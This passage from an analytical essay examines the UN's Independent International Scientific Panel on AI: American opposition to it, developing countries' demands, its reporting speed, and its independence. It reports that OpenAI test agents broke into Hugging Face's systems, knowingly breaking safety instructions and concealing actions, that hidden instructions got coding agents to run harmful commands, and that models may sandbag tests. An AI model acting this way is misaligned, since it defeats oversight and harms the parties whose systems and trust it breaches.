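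The best American answer is that a report can influence rules without containing any. Its writers choose which dangers to describe and how much space to give each, and governments then discuss what the report covers. The Panel's supporters want it to have this effect. On the day of the vote, a Group of 77 (2026) statement asked for the Panel's findings to inform the Global Dialogue's policy discussions and spoke of an "urgent need for comprehensive international frameworks". At the June briefing, the bloc asked whether it could expect "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China's representative also hoped for recommendations. Even Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, did not fully separate the Panel's findings from policy advice. She told the delegates that policy was their job, then added, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

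Guterres has since given the American side more evidence by calling for an international framework with independent oversight. In September, Trump told the Assembly that there was a "globalist scheme" to control AI. The phrase was hostile, but it was closer to what Guterres was proposing than Lovelace's talk of regulation had been in February. An American official could reasonably say that the Panel is an early step towards something the United States does not want, and that it is easiest to refuse at this stage.

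This is a convincing account of where the Panel's supporters hope to go, but a less convincing reason to vote against the Panel. No treaty on AI could bind the United States unless it chose to join, and Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (August 2026) concluded that the Geneva process "cannot impose binding constraints on the US or China". If American officials think UN discussions of AI are too fearful, they could try to contribute better evidence of its benefits. The two Americans on the Panel, the computer scientist Vipin Kumar and the linguist Martha Palmer, can't do this for them, since members do not represent their governments.

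The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* notes that the plan tells federal agencies to "leverage the U.S. position" in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies to argue for the American approach. CSIS saw a different policy in Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, where he seemed to want international bodies to matter as little as possible. CSIS also thought that American absence left an opening for China, and if so, the United States is making one of its own worries more likely to come true.

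### American technology in place of UN rules

In New Delhi, Kratsios also offered other governments American technology, with help paying for it and running it. He led a delegation that included William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

The main product is what officials call the American AI stack, meaning everything a country needs to run AI, from chips and data centres at the bottom to models and finished applications at the top. The American AI Exports Program sells it in packages. Kratsios announced several additions:

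- A **National Champions Initiative** to fit partner countries' own AI companies into the packages.
- An **AI Agent Standards Initiative**, to develop standards for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, will run it, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026).
- New **financing** for developing countries that import the stack, through bodies such as the Export-Import Bank of the United States and a new fund at the World Bank.
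- A technology branch of the **Peace Corps**, which will send skilled volunteers to help put AI to work in public services.

Kratsios called the result "real AI sovereignty". He argued that no country can build the whole stack alone, so a country becomes more independent by owning and using the best technology available now than by waiting until it can make its own. He said of the data centres American companies would build abroad, "They build it; it's yours." Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* observed that he had adapted his pitch to an audience that cared about sovereign AI, and was no longer promoting one standard American package.

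He also said that the United States did not want to impose global standards. This is hard to reconcile with the statement on the government's *AI Action Plan* website that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". CSIS notes that the executive order behind the export programme likewise aims for the world to adopt American technology, standards and governance models. The United States therefore does have a plan for global standards, which would spread through its products. A health ministry that builds its services on an American model also accepts the developer's decisions about what the model will refuse to do and when to replace it, and no other government gets a vote on those decisions.

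Some American analysts doubt that the offer is as generous as it sounds. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the American and Chinese plans, finds that the American plan generally aims to make other countries dependent on American products and treats partners mostly as customers or obstacles. It also points out that broad American export controls limit what companies can sell abroad. In July 2026, Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution wrote that an embargo on Anthropic's latest models "scorches" the administration's hopes of exporting American AI. Customers may own the building and the chips, but this offers less reassurance if Washington can withhold the newest models.

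Even so, many governments have backed American-led efforts on AI. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, had 24 signatories after its second summit in June 2026, and 34 countries joined the United States in a statement supporting AI-led growth, according to Tanner and colleagues. The ten that joined Pax Silica that month included Costa Rica, which had led the negotiations on the Panel with Spain, and El Salvador, whose ambassador was about to co-chair the Global Dialogue. Germany and the European Union joined too. These governments evidently don't think they have to choose between American technology and a UN process.

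### What China and the developing countries want

Developing countries complain that other people own AI. According to figures from the Panel's preliminary report that Tanner and colleagues cite, the United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15 per cent, leaving about a tenth for everyone else. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council in 2025 that Africa has 18 per cent of the world's people but 1 per cent of the world's capacity to store and process data, and that only 38 per cent of the continent has internet coverage.

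These governments worry about their role in AI as well as their share of it. Costa Rica's representative said at the June briefing that Latin America and the Caribbean must not become "mere users, markets, data sources, or testing grounds" for technologies from elsewhere. Bangladesh's representative asked how countries that use AI but don't develop it could stop others from exploiting their dependence on large technology companies. That question applies to Kratsios's offer as much as to anything the UN might do.

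Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 at both meetings. In February it asked for capacity-building, affordable financing, technology transfer and fair access to data, and insisted that any international framework respect national sovereignty. Lovelace cited sovereignty the same day to reject a UN role. But a government with no AI companies of its own may want a UN role to protect its sovereignty, since a foreign company may seem a bigger threat to its independence than a UN committee.

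In June the bloc asked the co-chairs what the Panel would recommend to give poorer countries access to technology, how to finance that access, and what to do about barriers such as patents and other intellectual property. Most of these are political questions, which the Panel's mandate does not let it settle. Bengio's refusal to make recommendations therefore disappointed the Group of 77, though it reassured critics like Kratsios.

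India supported the bloc's statement but took a different position on this. Its representative asked the Panel to keep strictly to its mandate and avoid "policy prescription". The representative accepted that AI's risks deserve careful study, but said they "should not become the sole focus of the Panel's work", and that the Panel should give equal attention to how developing countries can benefit from AI in areas such as farming, schools and health care. India has good grounds for this, since Resolution 79/325 calls for an assessment of opportunities as well as risks.

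China's priorities are close to the bloc's. Its representative told the United Nations in February that capacity-building should be a "core issue" for the Panel. In June China's delegate said that the world "does not want to see an AI Iron curtain", and called for countries to share knowledge and release AI technology as open source. Lee Jae-myung, the president of South Korea, an American ally, had used a similar image in September 2025, when he warned the Security Council of a "silicon curtain" between countries with AI and countries without it.

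China also has reasons of its own. At that Security Council meeting, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "high fences around a small yard", a phrase American officials had used for strict controls on a few key technologies. CSIS reads this as a reference to American export controls, and argues that China sees UN-based governance as a way to weaken American leadership and win friends. Open-source technology also suits China, because countries that can't afford or don't trust American systems often turn to Chinese models that anyone can download. Chatham House describes this as a difficult choice. China is also an odd member of a coalition of excluded countries, because it has the second-largest share of computing power. None of this makes the other countries' complaints less justified, since an Algerian hospital without a data centre has the same problem whatever China's motives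 are.

China has taken some steps to support this position. It led a General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building in 2024 and promised developing countries 200 training programmes on AI and the digital economy. It has also been building its own AI organisation outside the UN. By the summer of 2026, 29 countries had agreed to establish it.

In June, Russia's representative asked for a report that was "politically neutral", avoided military uses of AI and prioritised the interests of the "global majority", Russian diplomats' term for most countries outside the West. He was concerned that a small group of states controlled the infrastructure and expertise. But he also asked how people could keep control of AI when models are helping to build their successors, one of the most alarming questions in AI safety. Nine months earlier, in an argument rather like Lovelace's, Russia's representative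 had told the Security Council that AI in general did not obviously fall within its mandate, and complained that Western states had too many of its seats. Russia seems to accept a UN role more readily in the General Assembly, where the West is easier to outvote.

### Capacity first or safety first

The six months of consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, provide the clearest evidence of what governments as a whole want. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

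One likely reason is that most governments represent developing countries, where a shortage of computing power and trained staff is a more immediate problem than losing control of an advanced model. Researchers and campaigners who write to the UN about AI are more likely to worry about losing control. The ranking shows only that governments would start with other problems, not that they think safety is unimportant. In June Algeria's representative raised experts' warnings about systems becoming too powerful and autonomous, then asked where countries with limited resources should concentrate their efforts.

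This puts many developing countries closer to Kratsios than their votes suggest. He too thinks that international discussions dwell on danger, that developing countries are falling behind, and that these countries need financing and skills. India's warning about the "sole focus" is similar to his argument. They disagree about who should provide the help and on what terms. Kratsios offers finance for buying American products, while the Group of 77 wants technology transfer, which would let countries make more of their own.

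Guterres could still answer that the two priorities depend on each other. Uganda's representative said in June that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI systems. A regulator that can't test a model has to rely on the company's claims about it, so building capacity is partly a safety measure. Britain's representative supported building capacity through scientific expertise, evaluation methods and shared tools, "rather than infrastructure alone". The harder dispute seems to be over infrastructure. Training a few dozen government scientists is cheap and makes everyone safer. Data centres cost far more, and the countries asking for them hope to gain an industry as well.

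### The proposed Global Fund on AI

Guterres's main response to these demands is a Global Fund on AI, which he promoted in New Delhi in February 2026. It would pay for skills, data, affordable computing power and "inclusive ecosystems" in developing countries. Guterres said that without investment, many countries "will be logged out of the AI age". The fund's target is $3 billion, which he described as less than one per cent of a single technology company's annual revenue. He also welcomed a new network for countries to help each other with AI training and institutions.

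Guterres had already raised the idea in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that he had just presented a report on "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building and urged member states to support them.

The $3 billion fund is tiny by the industry's standards. Kratsios said in New Delhi that America's four largest AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. At that rate, they would spend $3 billion in less than two days. Divided equally among the members of the Group of 77, the fund would come to about $22 million per country, which could pay for university courses, useful datasets and time on shared computers. It would not give any country an AI industry that could compete with America's or China's, and Guterres, who speaks of "basic capacity", doesn't claim that it would.

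The fund would meet only some of the Group of 77's demands. It could pay for training and computing time, but it would not settle what happens to patents or remove the American export controls that China objects to. It also gives the United States little reason to change its mind, because American agencies already have programmes that help developing countries buy American equipment, whereas a UN fund might pay for Chinese systems. The companies may be easier to persuade. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, spoke about closing gaps in capacity at the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025, which the American government did not attend. Guterres argues that the businesses building AI would benefit if more people could use it.

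Guterres was still asking for money in Geneva in July 2026, and his successor will have to do most of the fundraising. The next session of the Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, would be an obvious place to ask for pledges.

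## Whether scientific assessment can keep pace with AI

In March 2026, Guterres told the Panel that it was in a race against time. The Panel then had no working methods, no draft and about four months until the Global Dialogue in Geneva. Its members finished their preliminary report in time and had added two thematic briefs by late November, so they can evidently summarise research quickly. But careful research on AI's effects often takes years, and companies release new systems every few months, so even a prompt summary partly describes AI that people have already stopped using.

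### A report in 120 days

The members released the report on 1 July, 120 days after their first meeting and less than five months after the General Assembly appointed them. Maria Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members wrote it "in about a month and a half", according to the automatic record on UN Transcripts. She said its figures ran through May and that "in this field, that already feels like a while ago".

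Yoshua Bengio explained the Panel's process to the General Assembly on 19 June, according to a UN transcript of the briefing. The Panel picked seven themes that mattered for policy and set up a working group for each. Members ranked the groups by how much they thought they could contribute to each. A volunteer in each group kept it on schedule and circulated drafts, but had no extra say. Members could read other groups' drafts and sit in on their meetings, and all 40 met every week.

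In April the panel's members met for three days in Madrid and discussed the report's structure and scope. They also formed a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each theme, to make urgent decisions about the text. By Bengio's count, most members had two or three meetings a week. The United Nations, which published the report, counted more than 60 online meetings in total. That is a lot to ask of unpaid people with other jobs, and they may not be able to keep it up for three years.

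Bengio said it was clear from the beginning that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI could not produce a comprehensive report on this schedule, which is why the Panel called the report preliminary. The members covered what they saw as the most pressing opportunities and risks and left the rest for later. They also put off wider consultation with outside experts, which Bengio said the Panel might set up. The first full report should be ready for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report*.

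The members wrote by consensus, though none of them had to endorse every point. Ressa called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. Consensus makes it harder for critics to dismiss the report as alarmist. But in a fast-moving field, new evidence is usually thin and disputed, so a consensus report will tend to tone down early warnings or leave them out until there are more studies.

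### What the Panel found

The Panel's central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. Its findings fall into seven domains, one for each working group. The table gives an example of the preliminary report's evidence on each.

| Domain | Example |
|---|---|
| AI science and where it is heading | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts made very hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. |
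| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease that diabetes causes. |
| The economy | Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to other workers. Danish data show almost no effect. |
| Security, systems and the environment | By hiding instructions in material that AI coding agents read, attackers got popular agents to run harmful commands up to 84% of the time. |
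| Human rights, information and democracy | Additional training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive, and the way people prompt it can add another 27%. |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes. |
| Management and governance | More than 40 kinds of governance instrument exist, but governments and companies rarely measure whether they work. |

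The Panel also reports that the United States and China, which have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI clusters, produce most of the notable AI models. In 2025 American institutions accounted for 59 of them, Chinese institutions for 35 and the rest of the world for 13. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models. So a few companies decide how to train the most capable systems, what safeguards to add and when to release them.

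The Panel is most confident about the benefits of AI tools designed for one specific job and used where people and institutions are ready for them. The Indian eye screening worked partly because a care network already existed to treat the patients it identified. A randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye shows what can go wrong when such conditions are missing. Compared with students without AI, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on mathematics practice problems, and those with a tutoring version that gave hints and step-by-step guidance did 127 per cent better. But the students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed when tested later, which a school could not have learned from the practice scores alone.

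The Panel acknowledges that the economic findings are much less certain. Cautious forecasters expect AI to add less than 1 per cent over ten years to total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from the same labour and capital. Others expect national income to be 5 to 7 per cent higher over the same period. In one scenario of full automation, output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. Because the range is so wide, a finance minister can do little more than prepare for several outcomes.

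The most up-to-date part of the report is probably a box on Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 AI developers and other large companies launched projects to use such models for defence. Within weeks the models had found many unknown flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. The Panel published all this by 1 July, so a committee of 40 can take in new evidence in under three months. It relied on accounts from Anthropic and Mozilla because they had the information first.

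### The quality of the report

Few outsiders seem to have assessed the report's science in public. The most substantial criticism comes from the writer Eryk Salvaggio (2026). In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, he argues that the Panel's definition of AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" leaves out the people who develop and train the machines. He finds a similar drift in official definitions since 2019, and expects policies that rely on the report to repeat the omission. He also points out that the Panel contradicts its own definition elsewhere, when it attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

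Salvaggio is right about the definition, but his title overstates the problem. The Panel says in the same report that developers engineer AI's persuasiveness and that many important decisions "sit inside private firms". At the launch, Bengio told a reporter that AI "is not some God-given thing" and that people develop it under rules and incentives they can change. The full report contains plenty about human responsibility, but a government that copied the definition into a law might miss it.

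There are also some signs of haste. The Panel's summary compares the jobs of 2018 with those of 1945, but the main text gives the earlier year as 1940. A note on evaluation sends readers to the wrong section. To support its claim that AI tools have produced gains where teachers were well prepared, the Panel cites a 2017 study of One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children computers. None of this affects the main findings, but a laptop study is poor evidence about AI tutors, and an outside reviewer would probably have caught the problem.

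### How quickly the figures age

A measure from METR, a research group that tests AI systems, illustrates the race against time. METR times human experts on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents, systems that can plan and act with little supervision. An agent that can do a task that takes an expert an hour has a "time horizon" of one hour, however long the agent itself takes. METR's main figure is the task length at which an agent succeeds in about half of its attempts.

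According to the preliminary report, this length has been doubling every four to seven months. The Panel's chart shows a doubling time of 6.6 months in earlier years and 4.6 months since October 2024. If the length doubles every *d* months, it grows in a year by a factor of 2^(12/*d*):

- With a doubling time of seven months, 2^(12/7) is about 3.3.
- With a doubling time of four months, 2^(12/4) is exactly 8.

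Suppose an agent can do a one-hour task when the Panel publishes an annual report. By the next report, agents can do tasks of roughly three hours to a full working day. A government that has just read the first report may be thinking about a tool that helps programmers with small jobs, when companies already sell one that can do a day's work. The Panel is modelled on the IPCC, which reports every six to seven years. On that cycle, even the slower of these rates would multiply the task length by more than a thousand between reports.

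The Panel wrote that if the trend continued, agents would soon complete tasks that take human programmers days or weeks. By December 2026, leading systems were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The measure covers only software engineering and research tasks, and a system that writes good code may still be bad at handling physical objects or working in Tigrinya. An agent that succeeds half the time is also far too unreliable to run a hospital's records by itself. The Panel lists reliability, complex projects and factual accuracy among AI's remaining weaknesses. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents beat human researchers when the task took up to two hours, but their success rate fell on eight-hour tasks. The Panel says these results are out of date and newer systems probably do better.

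A model's test score could be too high or too low. The model may have seen the answers to a public test during training, in which case a high score is weak evidence that it can answer new questions. Some models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use, and might perform below their ability when tested.

The biggest omission is AI's effect on people's lives, which changes much more slowly than its test performance. The Panel notes that factories had electricity for decades before it clearly raised their productivity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings around electric motors. A similar delay may explain why AI's test scores have risen sharply while Danish wages and working hours have hardly changed. The report's American employment figure is also still fairly accurate. In August 2026 Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, the Stanford researchers who produced it, put employment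 of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI 19 per cent below that of their peers. This gap is larger than the one in the report, but the difference would hardly lead anyone to a different policy.

Much of the report will therefore stay accurate for longer than the doubling time suggests. The world has more than 7,000 languages, and AI models work well in only a small fraction of them. In Tigrinya, for example, machine translation has turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticide. Recent studies find that the gap between dominant languages and the others isn't narrowing. A yearly report is probably frequent enough to track problems like this one, but it is too infrequent to track AI's hacking skills, where the best score on a standard test rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year.

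### The evidence gap

Publishing more often would only partly help, because the Panel can't summarise research that doesn't exist yet. The evidence gap is the delay between an AI system's spread and solid research on its effects. To find out how chatbots affect children's learning, researchers have to recruit schools, run lessons for months, test the students and analyse the results, and by then the students are using a different chatbot.

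The Panel calls the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", citing the International AI Safety Report, Bengio's other project, for the idea. Governments that act now may choose the wrong rules, but if they wait for better evidence, it may come too late to prevent the harm. The preliminary report lists questions that the Panel cannot yet answer with confidence, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies, how much it helps people outside governments make biological weapons, and whether existing rules work.

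Bengio's answer is to weigh the stakes and decide before the evidence is complete. He told the Assembly in June that decisions about AI would have lasting consequences and that "we may not have a lot of time" to make the important ones. At the launch, he said science cannot guarantee that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm, according to UN News' *'The science is here'*. In the report, the Panel calls governing under uncertainty normal but warns that some mistakes with AI may be irreversible.

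A town can reasonably build a flood wall without proof that a flood will come next year, as long as there is a reasonable chance of one and the wall costs less than the likely damage. For AI, the same reasoning favours measures that impose little burden and are easy to undo. If a government makes companies report serious accidents and the danger turns out to be small, it has caused some unnecessary paperwork and can repeal the rule. If it does nothing and the danger is real, it may not get another chance to prevent the harm. A ban on a whole type of AI would need much stronger evidence, because patients and schools would also lose the benefits.

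The argument's weakness is that a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any rule. To weigh the stakes, governments need some idea of how likely the disaster is, but the Panel doesn't put a probability on catastrophic outcomes. It may be right not to, because 40 experts would be unlikely to agree on a number and any figure would look more precise than it was. But governments then have to guess the likelihood, which is the most important part of the calculation. American officials such as Kratsios, who think fear has already shaped AI policy too much, could accept the principle and still do very little.

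The Panel also describes ways to shorten the gap. One is to monitor AI systems after release through anonymised usage data and accident reports, as regulators do with medicines. The European Union will require companies to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, and the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology keep public databases. Researchers can also build tests in which an agent does real work instead of answering quiz questions, though these are expensive and few organisations have paid for them.

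Most of these ideas depend on the companies. There is no common standard for sharing usage data, and government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to show them. This limited access seems to be a bigger obstacle than the Panel's timetable. Even a faster committee would have to wait for someone to publish unless it had the companies' data, which would let scientists study a new system within weeks of its release.

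### Thematic briefs

The Panel uses thematic briefs to respond to events between its annual reports. The first came out on 21 September 2026, the day before the General Assembly's annual debate began. It dealt with an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the events to between May and July, so the brief appeared roughly seven to twelve weeks after they ended. Without the brief, governments would have had to wait until May 2027 for the Panel's view.

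In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that although people stopped this incident, they can't count on keeping control of AI agents, especially more capable ones. The Panel's immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. It was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. If so, better security might not be enough, because a future agent could understand it and plan around it.

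Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The agents were taking part in a test, but the systems they broke into were real and belonged to another company. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

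The lesson about pace is plausible, but the break-in shows only that safeguards failed once. To show that safeguards are falling behind, the Panel would need to measure them over time, as METR does with task length, and it has no comparable chart for them. The brief strengthens the case by placing the incident alongside wider research on agents that pursue unintended goals.

Publishing faster leaves less time for checking. The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", which suggests a lighter review than the report had, at least of the wording. That seems reasonable for a warning about a recent event, provided that readers know the review was lighter. A diplomat should probably give the brief less weight than the annual report, and use it mainly to decide which questions to ask OpenAI.

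The second brief, on capacity-building, followed two months later. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* lists it under 20 November, but according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the Panel presented it on 22 November, the day before the AI safety summit in Barbados. The Panel found that countries don't have to build the most advanced models to benefit from AI. They can use existing systems, adapt models that anyone can download, or build smaller ones for particular tasks. Data is the most reusable investment a country can make, but it currently attracts the least money. With good local data and rented computers, a country can adapt a language model at modest cost.

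This is practical advice for the developing countries that had asked the UN to put capacity first, but it is less convincing on safety. According to Xinhua, the Panel said that countries taking these routes can "sidestep many AI risks". They may avoid some, such as a foreign supplier cutting off access. But the Panel itself had warned in July that people who adapt a downloadable model can weaken or remove its safeguards. Users can also get around safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data, according to the UN's summary of the brief. And a country with only small, local models is still exposed to hackers who use large ones.

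The September brief responded to an emergency, while the November brief drew together research on a subject that changes slowly and could have gone into an annual report. Both came out just before a large diplomatic meeting, when ministers were most likely to read them. Neither subject was among the examples of planned briefs that the Panel gave in July, which included the environment, child safety and whether AI rules work. Changing the order after the break-in at Hugging Face was sensible, but any further briefs will compete with the full report due in May for the same volunteers' time.

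## Whether the Panel is independent enough to be trusted

Guterres's promise that the Panel would be independent depends on two safeguards: members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Governments do not seem to have controlled the preliminary report. It is harder to tell how well the safeguards protect the Panel from companies' influence, because it does not appear to have published its members' disclosures or any rules for acting on them.

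### What the members must disclose

Under Resolution 79/325, candidates had to disclose all conflicts of interest, including financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and those who joined the Panel must keep their disclosures up to date. Diplomats strengthened the disclosure rule for candidates during the negotiations. A draft that the UN (2025) posted in June only "encourages" candidates to disclose. But that draft covered "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts, and the text the UN General Assembly adopted omits those words. A perceived conflict is one that would make an outsider doubt a member's impartiality, even if it has no effect on the member's work. Leaving out perceived conflicts is probably a mistake for a body that depends on trust.

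The members are also UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without being on its staff. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source, according to the United Nations preliminary report. But a researcher could still hold back for fear of annoying an employer, even without instructions. Some governments can also punish people who annoy them. Maria Ressa told the General Assembly in June that her government "is no longer trying to jail me now".

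The resolution does not specify who reads the disclosures, whether the public may see them or when a member must step aside. It does require donors' contributions to be public.

### Governments and the comparison with the IPCC

Oweke, who negotiated for the developing countries, writes that independence from governments was contentious. His bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration, and a larger role in nominating experts. Global North countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence and mostly got their way. Governments could nominate candidates, but Guterres chose the 40 names and the Assembly voted on them as a single list.

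Governments are involved in the IPCC's work from beginning to end. Their plenary sets the rules of procedure, and they help choose the questions that the experts examine. The experts assess the research and write the report. Governments then comment on the drafts and approve the summary for policymakers line by line. According to Oweke, the politics of climate change has made these approvals increasingly difficult. IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, follows much the same process but takes about three years over an assessment, roughly half as long as the IPCC.

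The AI Panel has no stage at which governments approve its text. About 35 delegations spoke when the co-chairs briefed the Assembly on 19 June, but the Panel's members had apparently approved the text by then, and governments could only ask questions about it.

The Panel saves a great deal of time because governments do not go through its summary together. United Nations University (2025) argued that technologies like AI need faster reporting than traditional scientific panels provide, and the Panel could hardly have finished a report in four months if 193 governments had reviewed the summary together. The members can also write things that governments dislike. The preliminary report warns that concentrating AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and members from China, Iran and Russia were among those who accepted this wording. This is only weak evidence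 that members can write freely, because the sentence names no country, but diplomats would probably have argued about it for hours.

Because no government has approved anything in the AI report, the Panel loses what officials call ownership. A government that has approved a statement that humans are warming the climate can't easily dismiss it at the next negotiation as some scientists' opinion. But the United States, which objects to the Panel on grounds of sovereignty, can ignore the AI report's findings without contradicting itself.

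The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise during the negotiations, in which a separate advisory council would review the annual report and could add footnotes. Objections would then have been public, and the scientists would have kept control of the main text. Even this review would have taken time, and some governments might have used the footnotes to dispute every awkward finding. Because AI changes so quickly, leaving governments out of the drafting seems the better choice, though it makes the Panel's own procedures more important.

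Resolution 79/325 leaves those procedures for the Panel to define. The IPCC has a small bureau that mainly applies the rules its plenary sets. Oweke explains that the AI Panel's nearest equivalent, its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, has to write the rules as well as apply them. This gives a handful of people a lot of influence over how independent the Panel is in practice.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, are harsher in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Virginia Dignum sat on the High-Level Advisory Body that proposed the Panel. They say it is unclear whether governments filter the Panel's work and whether the Panel sets its own agenda. They are probably too suspicious on both points. The resolution gives governments no power to approve reports, the preliminary report's disclaimer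 says that the Panel "exercised full discretion" over the content, and Yoshua Bengio had told the Assembly that the members chose the seven themes themselves.

But governments control the Panel's future, and the Assembly may decide it within months of the first full report. The members therefore have some reason not to upset the governments that will vote.

### Ukraine's objection to the Russian member

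Ukraine abstained in the February vote because of the expert Russia had nominated. According to the United Nations, Ukraine's representative had "serious reservations" about this expert. He said the expert had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank, which raised "serious concerns regarding a potential conflict of interest".

Andrei Neznamov is the only Russian on the Panel. The United Nations lists him as a scientific lead at the AI Research Institute and as managing director of human-centric AI at Sberbank, though he does not run the bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Concern about his independence is reasonable, since a person with these jobs would find it hard to write freely about, say, how the Russian state uses AI.

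Other members have official roles too. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu works for CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The resolution bars UN employees from the Panel but not government employees. Barring government employees would have excluded some of the people who know most about how governments use AI. Ukraine presumably objects to the Russian state, with which it is at war, more than to official links in general. Public declarations would not remove that objection, but they would let other governments judge Neznamov by the same standard as the other members.

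### Employees of technology companies

Governments agreed much more easily that the Panel should be independent of big technology companies. Industry pays for a large share of AI research, and Oweke thinks this favours commercial uses over the study of AI's effects on society. Yet he counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology firms, and notes that some of these firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their employees. Judging by the UN's list, he means Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya; Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind; Maximilian Nickel of Meta; and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce.

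The four company employees on the Panel can't outvote the other 36 members, but one of them could have had considerable influence over a single chapter, because the Panel drafted its report in seven working groups with an average of fewer than six people in each. There is still good reason to include them, since a panel without anyone from industry might misunderstand how companies build their models. A sensible rule would require members to leave the room when the group discusses their employer. The Panel may already do this, but no published rule seems to require it.

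On 19 June, the European Union asked how the Panel manages conflicts of interest when many members are affiliated with technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes, according to *EU Statement* (2026) from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the Panel's internal discussions.

Ressa replied that it was healthy for governments and companies to take a close interest in the Panel, but that its members had built safeguards against interference from the start. According to the United Nations transcript, she listed continuing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on who can enter meetings or see documents. She said that when someone is worried about undue influence, members are "very transparent about it among the panel". These are good precautions, but outsiders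 still have to trust the Panel's 40 members to police one another.

In September, Ahmed (2026) alleged in the British news outlet Byline Times that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article's headline was *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*.

Ties to a donor do not prove that anyone changed a finding. Four days earlier, the Panel had published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which was unflattering to OpenAI. Even so, the allegation shows the disadvantage of keeping disclosures private. If the Panel publishes a connection before a journalist finds it, readers can decide how much it matters without suspecting that it was hidden.

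### The Panel's donors

The Panel names four donors in its preliminary report: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic organisation set up by eBay's founder. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel doesn't say how much each gave, whether they gave money or help in kind, or whether they attached conditions. They say this is not evidence that anyone has captured the Panel, but they find it awkward that a body that warns about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and a fortune from the technology industry.

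The Panel needs the money because the Assembly gave it no new budget. In June, Bengio told delegates that the April meeting in Madrid had been productive, asked them to keep paying for such meetings, and said he would appreciate "any contribution". Having to ask governments for travel money slightly weakens a co-chair's position when the Panel has bad news for them. Tucker and colleagues want donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody can connect one government's money with a particular report.

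Omidyar money doesn't seem to silence everyone who receives it. The website Tech Policy Press, which published their criticism, has also received grants from the Omidyar Network and discloses this below the article.

### The UN's own staff

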